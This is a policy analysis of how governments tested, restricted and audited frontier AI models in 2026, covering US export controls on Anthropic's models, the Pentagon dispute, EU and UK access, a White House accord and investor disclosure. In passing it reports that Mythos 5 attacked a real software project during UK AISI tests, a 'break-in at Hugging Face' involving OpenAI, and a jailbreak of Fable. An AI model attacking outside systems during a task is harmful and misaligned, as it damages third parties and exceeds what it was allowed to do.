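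The GPT-5.6 case supports this fairly well. Most users waited less than two weeks, trusted partners could work in the meantime, and OpenAI changed something as a result. The Fable case supports it much less. Officials acted on a jailbreak that seems to have given attackers nothing new, and they also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to repair software. Four weeks after the models returned, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during UK AISI's tests. This was a far more serious failure than Amazon's jailbreak, and there is no public evidence that the June talks dealt with that kind of risk.

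**No prior approval.** R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because inspectors can count machines by serial number but can't do the same with software. This argument fits open-weight models much better than it fits Fable, because Anthropic controlled access to Fable and could withdraw it in hours.

A broader argument against requiring approval is that it slows down defenders, invites favouritism and does not bind foreign developers. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable, and the Commerce Department could not switch it off. But the government's refusal to create an approval process did not protect Anthropic. Ten days after the executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, Lutnick used export powers under a different law to much the same effect. Preventing prior approval would also require Congress to narrow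 those powers.

**A power with published rules and court review.** Many critics of the June order still want the government to be able to stop dangerous models. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

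Published rules would probably have changed what happened in June. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. The government should not simply adopt a scale that companies wrote for themselves, but before sending the letter it could have asked how far the jailbreak took attackers beyond existing tools.

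Court review would have helped less. Legion Legaltech sued 11 days after the order, which lasted only another week. A judge would need to rule within days for review to matter. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which courts usually review agency decisions, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

Even so, this is the best of the three options, because officials who expect a judge to read their reasons have to write them down and check them first. A workable law would require written reasons within 48 hours, with any secret parts going to the judge and a security-cleared lawyer for the company. The restriction would end after 14 days unless the judge extended it. Officials could still act on the first evening in an emergency.

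### Constitutional limits on stopping publication

Any such law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance (a "prior restraint"). In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did temporarily bar a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

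The Constitution allows some approval schemes. In a 1965 case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court to defend a ban and to prove that the film was unprotected. By contrast, a ban imposed by an "is informed" letter starts at once, and the company or its customers have to find a way to sue.

The nearest precedent for software is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge to a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption code. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges settled the question.

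Publishing a model's weights is closer to what Bernstein did than selling access to Fable is, and judges might treat selling access as an ordinary commercial service. But Fable's users also receive text, and Legion Legaltech argued that sanctions law therefore protects the model as "informational materials". The government's position would be strongest if it blocked only answers containing working attack code. An order that stops all foreigners from using a model, even for homework, is much harder to defend.

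### The Defense Department as customer and opponent

The First Amendment also bars officials from punishing a company for what it says, which became an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed in early 2026, the department named Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

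Such a designation treats a supplier as a danger to the military's systems. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19.

Because the department had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. National security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", Lin wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin also thought the department's continued efforts to work with Anthropic after the designation were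 inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more willing to trust the department. In April it declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchases during a conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. Anthropic was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

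After these rulings, Anthropic had defeated one designation but was still subject to the other, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. The exact limits are unclear. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers defending the designation that Lin later struck down said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software. CCIA, a technology industry group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the definition of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain.

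The dispute also hurt the government. In June, parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

The memorandum NSPM-11 extended the risk to other companies and agencies, since its rule on ending contracts also applies to its policies on military use. A developer that insists on limits like Anthropic's may therefore lose civilian government customers as well as military ones. The government has a reasonable argument that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces fight. But it can act on that principle by buying from another company, without labeling the first a danger.

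### What this does to the sharing of bad news

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls on Fable as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Hegseth did not issue the controls, and there is no proof that the contract dispute caused them. But Anthropic's lawyers will now expect anything the company admits about a model to reach officials who want to win a separate dispute.

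When a security body can delay or block a release, a company can keep reporting but share less. It can test for fewer dangerous abilities, ask lawyers to soften a report, or wait until it has a fix before mentioning a fault. Each choice is easy to justify internally, and officials would probably never notice.

Outside researchers may now hesitate to report minor jailbreaks because a report can lead to a product's withdrawal, and a dishonest competitor could use such reports to delay a rival's launch. Amazon's jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's main product, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

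The public evidence so far is mildly reassuring. After these events, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in encryption, and Anthropic promised to alert officials to significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing. However, Anthropic made that promise on the day the department lifted the controls, when it could hardly have refused, and nobody can count the problems that companies chose not to report.

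The government could reduce the problem by restricting what it uses test results for. Officials should be able to use them to stop an imminent attack but not to decide a contract dispute, and the people negotiating contracts should not see them.

### Protections a company can seek

An agreement with a company doesn't remove the government's legal powers. BIS can still send a letter to a company that has an agreement with CAISI, for example. But written terms can slow a hasty decision, and they give a judge something to compare with what officials did. The best time to ask for written terms is before testing starts, when the government still wants access to the model.

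**Scope.** The terms should state which model versions officials will examine and which risks they will look for, and limit any restriction to the version with the fault. Amazon's jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, yet Lutnick's order also removed Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. The terms should also name those partners and let them keep using the model, as the June 26 letter eventually did.

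Lutnick's restriction applied "until further notice". A company should ask that any delay end on a fixed date, perhaps after 14 days, unless an official renews it in writing and explains what still needs fixing. It should also ask for 48 hours' notice and a chance to repair the fault, except when an attack is already under way.

OpenAI dealt with two White House offices, CAISI and the secretaries of commerce and the Treasury over a single release. A company dealing with several offices should ask for one named official who can approve the release, and a deputy who can approve it when that official is travelling. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, for example, was on his way to a summit in France in the days after the June 12 letter.

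A company's first appeal against a decision to delay or block a release should go to a senior official who did not make the decision, advised by technical experts who have no contract with the company or its rivals. The company should also keep its right to go to court and have a lawyer with security clearance who can read the secret evidence. Officials may refuse some of these terms, but a written refusal is still useful.

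Suppose a security official calls a developer on a Monday and asks it to hold back a model due on Thursday. The company could agree to delay the public release by a week while its named partners keep access. It would email the official the same day to record who had asked, which ability caused the concern and what evidence would resolve it. If other public models had the same ability, it would attach a comparison with them. If no answer came within the week, the company would appeal, and its board would decide whether to launch while the appeal continued.

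A developer can also reduce the damage from a sudden order by finding out in advance which customers can control their foreign staff's access, and by preparing an older model to take over. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to map every tool that depends on a frontier model and to record when access stopped and what replaced it. The developer should keep an equally careful record of every official request, including those made by phone. Lin's ruling relied heavily on what the Pentagon had done and said while it was calling Anthropic a threat.

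## Companies that answer to several governments

A developer that agrees terms with Washington also has customers, staff and computers in other countries, but each security body serves only one state. This became a problem for Europe in spring 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in software that runs European banks and government networks, but no EU institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. About 40 American companies and a few government bodies had access to them.

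*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups that want access to a high-risk model. Governments want to assess it, independent evaluators want to check its safety, and defenders want to use it to repair their own systems. A foreign government often wants both to assess a model and to use it, so a company should ask which kind of access the government wants before negotiating terms.

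### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. The British government set up the institute after the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025.

The institute relied on experts from the National Cyber Security Centre for its early cyber tests, according to the Financial Times' *US, UK ink AI pact modeled on intel-sharing agreements* (2024). The centre defends British networks, but it is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which also spies on foreign networks. A developer that gives the British government access to a model with strong hacking abilities therefore needs the same written limit on operational use that it would ask of the NSA.

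Like CAISI, UK AISI gets models because developers agree to provide them. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI work with both institutes voluntarily and give them deep access to their systems. The first British agreement dates from 2023. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) cited it as a reason to wait and see whether the similar American agreements would work. Access has improved since then. UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch, and it had tested Mythos Preview before any EU body could.

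The two institutes differ most in budget and openness. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, and it still publishes its findings, including its own mistakes in the July 2026 test incident and a comparison of how readily named models will attack outsiders. A developer that works with UK AISI should expect its model to appear in such a comparison. It can reasonably ask to check a draft for errors and for details that would help an attacker, but it shouldn't ask for a veto, because customers trust the results partly because developers can't suppress them.

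### What the European Union can demand

The EU has more legal power over developers than Britain does, but less authority over security. Its AI Act leaves national security to the member states. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models in the EU market. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, require access to do so and appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

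The Next Web wrote in June that the Act had no mechanism to make an American company share its most powerful model, which was too strong as a general claim but roughly right about Mythos Preview. The AI Office's enforcement powers were not due to start until August 2026, and they apply to models on the EU market, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. An inspection by the AI Office would also only check whether Anthropic was obeying the Act, so it would not give Europe a tool for finding flaws in its banks' software.

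A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, nevertheless threatened to use these powers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes him as saying that once they took effect, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. This reluctance may help explain why the agreement on Mythos involved a different body.

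### The agreement on Mythos

That body was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. After four or five meetings with Anthropic, Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to press their case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic then offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders.

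The offer left most of the terms open. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said the priority was to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. Europeans also worried about Anthropic's access to their systems. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the talks covered how far that access would extend when European bodies used the model. To search a program for flaws with a model that runs on someone else's computers, ENISA has to send the program there. The supplier, which answers to American law, could then learn where European software is weak.

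Less than two weeks later, US export controls cut off foreign users. The European Commission responded that such controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on September 10 that the agency was testing the model and had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that ENISA and Anthropic had negotiated for months over how much the agency could use the model, and that ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The export controls lasted less than three weeks, so they explain only a small part of the three-month wait.

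Neither side has published the terms. The public knows which agency has access and to which model, but not whether ENISA pays, what Anthropic can see, or whether ENISA can share its findings with member states or the AI Office. A developer should settle the question of sharing with the AI Office in writing, because a regulator could otherwise use what the developer frankly tells a cybersecurity agency as evidence against it.

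### Germany's new institute

The AI Act leaves national security to member states, which gives them a reason to build their own expertise. Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government formally announced it on August 31. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute would assess the risks of AI, examine laws for use in a crisis and encourage exchange with other states.

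Germany's AI safety and security institute is virtual for now, with a core staff at two existing agencies. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the Federal Office for Information Security covers security and the Federal Network Agency covers safety. The government plans to expand the institute's subjects and capacity later. Outside proposals would add weapons risks and loss of control over models. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a state-owned limited company, which would give it more freedom over pay.

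The institute has no regulatory role, but both of its host agencies regulate companies. Interest groups want the institute kept clearly separate from regulation so that developers will trust it. Their concern is reasonable, since a developer is unlikely to lend a model without safeguards to an official who might inspect the company the following month.

| Body | Main task | Can it require a developer to provide a model? |
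|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models and their safeguards | No |
| CAISI | Tests frontier models for security risks | No |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models | Yes, to evaluate models on the EU market |
| ENISA | Helps the EU defend its networks | No |
| German institute | Advises the government on the risks of advanced models | No |

### A promise to London and an objection from Washington

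Suppose a US developer has promised UK AISI four weeks of access to a new model, starting March 8, 2027, and plans to release it publicly on May 12. The NSA's director has found that Executive Order 14409 covers the model, and the US government has had access since March 1. On March 3, a Commerce Department official calls and asks the company to keep the model from the British for now.

The company first has to work out which of its obligations are legally binding.

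| What the company faces | Does it bind? |
|---|---|
| Its promise to UK AISI | Usually only as a promise, though a signed agreement may contain some binding terms, such as confidentiality |
| The official's telephone call | No |
| Early access for the US government under the executive order | No |
| A contract with a US agency | Yes, as far as its terms go |
| Secrecy rules on classified US test results | Yes |
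| An export-control letter | Yes, with criminal and civil penalties |

The executive order's section on early access, as printed in the Federal Register, doesn't mention foreign governments. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order doesn't define the "other trusted partners" who may receive a covered model after the US government. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner and the US government takes the full 30 days, UK AISI gets the model on March 31. Its four weeks of testing then end on April 28, leaving two weeks to fix faults before the release. If the company offers the US government only a week, it can keep its promise to the UK on the exact date.

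A request about timing is fairly easy to handle. The company should reply by email, asking what the legal basis is and whether the official objects to the date or to any British access at all. It should also tell UK AISI that the date may slip. Without an order, the company is free to go ahead, but after June 2026 it would have to consider that an order might follow.

If the Commerce Department sends a letter like the one to Anthropic, the company must stop, whatever it has promised. It can't get around the letter by having its London office run the tests, because giving British employees controlled technology is also an export. It should apply for a licence that names UK AISI. Lutnick's letter of June 26 is a useful precedent, since it let listed organisations use Mythos 5 while the wider controls remained.

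In the meantime, UK AISI could send its test questions to CAISI, whose staff would run them and ask permission to return the results. This is a poor substitute, because good testers adapt each question to the previous answer. It is still better than no British test, particularly for a model that British hospitals and banks will soon use.

The company can avoid much of this trouble when it drafts its agreement with UK AISI. The agreement should say that access is subject to US law, that the company will tell UK AISI within a day, if the law permits, of any request to delay access, and that any missed access date will be replaced with another before public release. Before signing, the company should ask CAISI in writing whether it objects.

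According to RUSI, Microsoft publicly promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. An AI developer could make the same promise to UK AISI. The promise would mostly be a sign of good faith, because a release can be complete before a judge rules.

### Does the US framework limit sharing with other governments?

Nobody outside the framework can say for certain, and Conner still listed the question as open in October 2026.

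The framework probably doesn't contain a complete ban. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 a month after officials briefed the companies, and UK AISI has continued to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But officials may have granted exceptions privately, and they may still want Washington to go first, which is how RUSI interprets the order. It is also unclear who kept Mythos 5.1 from ENISA, since Anthropic may have had its own commercial or security reasons.

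The White House could answer the question in one sentence without revealing anything about the secret benchmark. Until it does, an ally can't tell whether a model is late because the company is slow or because Washington has intervened.

### China's draft export controls

China, like the United States, restricts what its developers may send abroad. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It doesn't cover foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that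 one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft restricts remote use less than the American order of June, which barred foreigners from sending Fable 5 any queries. But a Chinese developer would presumably need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign government's computers for testing. If a model is open-weight, foreign testers can avoid this problem by downloading it.

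### What governments do together

Allied agencies cooperate most easily on advice. In May 2026, six agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company that sells an agent in all five countries can design it around one set of recommendations, and a hospital can cite the same document when it questions a supplier. But guidance doesn't require any government to share a secret or let another government use a model first, so agreement on guidance is weak evidence that the same countries could agree on access.

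Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 to work together on AI testing. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that August, the institute said it would work with its British counterpart to give them feedback on safety improvements, according to a news report carried by techyes. This lets a developer discuss a fault with both institutes at once.

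Executive Order 14409 may have weakened this arrangement by giving the NSA the main role. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found it unclear whether the order's access programme would connect with CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. CAISI is the natural partner for UK AISI, and GCHQ is the natural partner for the NSA. If cooperation moves to the two intelligence agencies, it may still work well for governments, but the public will see less of it.

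### Shared testing or separate testers

The practical case for allied coordination is that experts are scarce and tests are risky. Each additional government that borrows a model without safeguards adds a place where it could escape control or be stolen. Coordination would also help developers resist pressure. RUSI argues that without a shared standard for access, each company negotiates alone, and one that has just been named a supply chain risk is in no position to refuse. The terms also need work, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define it.

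The US government has its own reasons to coordinate with other governments. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the June order undermined the administration's plan to spread American AI abroad by strengthening other governments' desire for "AI sovereignty". A group of British defence and technology companies has announced plans for a national frontier model, and the French bank BNP Paribas has expanded its work with the developer Mistral. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. US testing before release will offer less protection as more countries turn to models developed outside the United States.

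The best argument for national testers also comes from June, when allies lost access to two frontier models overnight and had no say in the decision. A government that relied entirely on CAISI's results would have to trust an institute that has reportedly stopped publishing them and that reports informally to the White House. Separate testers also catch different problems. UK AISI discovered Mythos 5's attack on a real software project seven weeks after the model's release, although the US government had also examined the model.

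Independent evaluators could serve several governments at once. Tanner and colleagues describe a dialogue whose participants generally agreed that such evaluators were needed alongside the state institutes. But the evaluators also depend on developers for access, and RUSI observes that some have begun to align their work with national-security bodies.

Coordinating the expensive and dangerous parts of testing seems worthwhile, but each government should reach its own judgement. A developer could keep the model in one secure environment, where American, British and European testers would each run their own tests under the same rules on internet access and monitoring. They would share their methods and results and remain free to disagree in public. Smaller countries could rely on these results for most models, provided they kept a few specialists who could repeat a test when the result affected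 their own hospitals or power grid.

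## Fitting security involvement with boards, auditors, investors and customers

Directors, auditors, investors and courts can judge a company only on what it discloses, but its work with security bodies is often secret. The NSA's benchmark is classified, the August testing framework is unpublished, and Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will not reveal how they found weaknesses in encryption. A company that holds back a model after a secret test has to justify an expensive decision to people who may not be told the reason.

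Secrecy and financial disclosure often conflict less than they seem to, because people owed financial information seldom need the technical secret. An investor should be told that a launch will slip by a month and roughly what that will cost, but not which systems the model can break into. The conflict is harder to resolve for a board, which may have to decide whether the danger justifies the delay.

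### The White House accord

So far the federal government has mostly left companies to check themselves. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

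The accord has four steps. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Step | What each company does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for hacking that nobody intended | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
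| Internal monitoring | Gives a team the job of checking that the controls work and that faults get fixed | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hires an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
| Board committee | Has independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aims to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The first step covers models "during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. That goes further than Executive Order 14409, whose 30-day period may never begin if a company uses a model only internally. The first step would clearly have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

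The auditor will assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules written by others, but the safety auditor will apparently have only the company's own minimum standards, which are due a month after the auditor is. If the board committee meets by the end of January, it will probably rely on the internal team's account, because the auditor will barely have started.

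The design resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud. For financial reporting, that law also relies on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The Force's chair, Jay Clayton, knows that system well from running the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, from 2017 to 2020. But the accord has no equivalent of Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that executives certify the accounts, its threat of prison for those who knowingly certify false ones, or the body it created to inspect auditors.

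#### What enforces it

No law enforces the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to the accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

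The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. A listed company that falsely tells investors it has met the commitments may be liable for misleading them. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the Force, can sue companies that deceive consumers. A company's lawyers will therefore want its public claims about the accord to be modest and exact.

#### What security bodies see

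The audit reports go to the company's own directors. Published accounts of the four steps mention no right for CAISI, the NSA or any other agency to read them. The intelligence director could ask for a copy, and few companies would want to refuse. But an agency would learn more, and the company would be better protected, if they agreed beforehand that CAISI would receive the auditor's findings on cyber and weapons risks and could not pass them to anyone who negotiates contracts. CAISI reports informally to the White House, which makes that restriction harder to rely on.

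Sharing information in the other direction, from security agencies to auditors, is more difficult. An auditor who doesn't know that the NSA found a serious weakness may certify the control that failed. Each company should choose an audit firm with at least one or two staff who hold security clearances, and let those staff compare the secret findings with the audit's conclusions. The cleared staff could then tell the board that the audit needs more work on one control without saying why.

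### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further than the White House by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement at the start of 2028.

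The accord's auditors should be in place a year before the Illinois audits start, but the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The Illinois audits recur, which makes it much harder for a company to delay an awkward one. A sensible company would hire one auditor for both and use 2027 to practice for the Illinois audits.

Only the federal government can grant security clearances, so Illinois cannot give the auditor one. If a developer's most serious test results are classified, an auditor working under state law may have to issue an opinion without seeing them. The auditor should then disclose in the opinion that it excludes classified testing, so that a hospital or bank in Chicago at least knows what the audit did not cover.

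### Directors who are not cleared

Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks most central to the business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. The risk that a frontier model attacks third parties is at least as central to an AI developer as food safety is to Blue Bell, so the fact that information was classified would be a poor excuse for a board that never asked about that risk.

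Defence contractors have long experience with this problem. Federal rules let a director without a clearance stay on a contractor's board if a formal resolution excludes that person from classified material. Lockheed Martin has a Classified Business and Security Committee of directors with clearances. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee or a competent expert, so the rest of the board may accept the committee's judgement without seeing the classified material.

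Relying on a committee isn't the same as not asking. Uncleared directors can put several useful questions to it:

- Did every cleared director agree, and did the company's own engineers?
- Can models already on the market do the same thing?
- What would have to change before release, and who will check that it has?
- Did an official order the delay, or request it?

None of the answers has to reveal how an attack works. If officials object even to the last question, the board should ask for the objection in writing, since a company can't assess its legal position without knowing whether it is under an order.

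At least two directors should hold clearances, so that one can contradict the other. They should not all be former officials of the agency that did the testing. The government can still revoke any director's clearance. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted him about the 2020 election. He also ordered them to suspend the clearances of other people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. A cleared director who resists an agency could therefore lose access during a dispute. The company should have a third cleared director in reserve, and the full board should know immediately if anyone's access ends.

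### What investors are entitled to know

US securities law doesn't require a company to disclose every material fact immediately. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*, whether a possible event, such as a government delay, is material depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

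A company must disclose material facts at particular times: when it sells shares, when it files quarterly and annual reports, when one of a list of specified events occurs, and when leaving the fact out would make something it says misleading. Suppose a company tells investors in February to expect a new model in April, then agrees in March to wait until May. Courts disagree about how far it must correct the February statement, but it may not repeat it. Nasdaq is stricter than the statute and expects its listed companies to publish material information promptly, except in unusual circumstances.

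#### The exception for classified matters

SEC rules forbid companies to put classified information in their filings. A company instead files a statement from the relevant agency confirming that the information is classified. A separate provision of the Securities Exchange Act can excuse a company cooperating on a national-security matter from some record-keeping and internal-control duties. An agency head must first issue a specific written directive under the president's authority, and each directive expires after a year unless renewed. In 2006 President George W. Bush assigned the president's role in this process to the director of national intelligence. Clayton, who now holds that post, previously enforced the duties that such a directive can suspend.

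Neither exception covers much of what happened to AI companies in 2026. A phone call asking OpenAI to limit a launch does not become classified because a security official made it. Even when the reason for an event is secret, a company can usually disclose the effect on its business. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin told investors that it had lost $950 million on a classified aeronautics programme, without saying what the programme was. An AI developer could just as easily say that it expects to release a model a month late because of security testing.

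#### The delay for cyber incidents

Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The attorney general can postpone the report by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, a second can add 30 more, and in extraordinary circumstances a third can add 60, for 120 in all. Companies normally ask through the FBI, and a company that waits too long after deciding that an incident is material will probably not get a postponement. AT&T received two postponements in 2024 before it disclosed that hackers had taken records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts.

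This rule would probably apply if a spy copied a listed developer's model weights, since it covers intrusions into a company's own systems. It does not cover a model that turns out to be dangerous, or a mathematical weakness in encryption, because neither involves a break-in. In those cases, there is no fixed deadline for disclosure and no official can postpone it, so the company has to work out from the general rules what to say and when.

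### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. It had confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus on June 1, eleven days before the Commerce Department's order shut down its two newest models. The account of the government risk therefore changed considerably during the process. Within days of the order, Fortune (2026) asked whether a valuation near $1 trillion fully reflected a government "willing to switch off its flagship product overnight".

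Anthropic's final prospectus describes the export restrictions, the shutdown for all customers and the chance of similar action in future, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also covers the Pentagon's supply chain designation and the president's February instruction to agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and says the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, adds that the filing warns of future orders or laws that could limit where Anthropic deploys its models. The filing also warns that the company's stance on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

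Warnings like these can be boilerplate. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, especially those that sell to government, routinely warn about policy changes. Anthropic's warnings are better than most because they describe events that had already happened. But the passages that reporters picked out are about the government acting against Anthropic. Investors also need to know about the more ordinary case, in which the company cooperates and releases a model a few weeks late. An estimate of what a month's delay costs would have been more useful to them than another paragraph on reputational harm.

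The encryption findings are a harder case. VandeHei dates the companies' private talks with officials to the summer, but the government first confirmed the discoveries on December 2, thirteen days after Anthropic's shares began trading. On the public evidence, buyers probably had no right to know about the findings, which were not a product and probably did not change what the company was worth. Buyers would also struggle to show a loss. The law on prospectuses measures damages from the offer price at most, and Fortune reported the shares about 45% above that price on December 4. The case for disclosure would be stronger if, before the sale, the NSA had asked Anthropic to pause a line of research.

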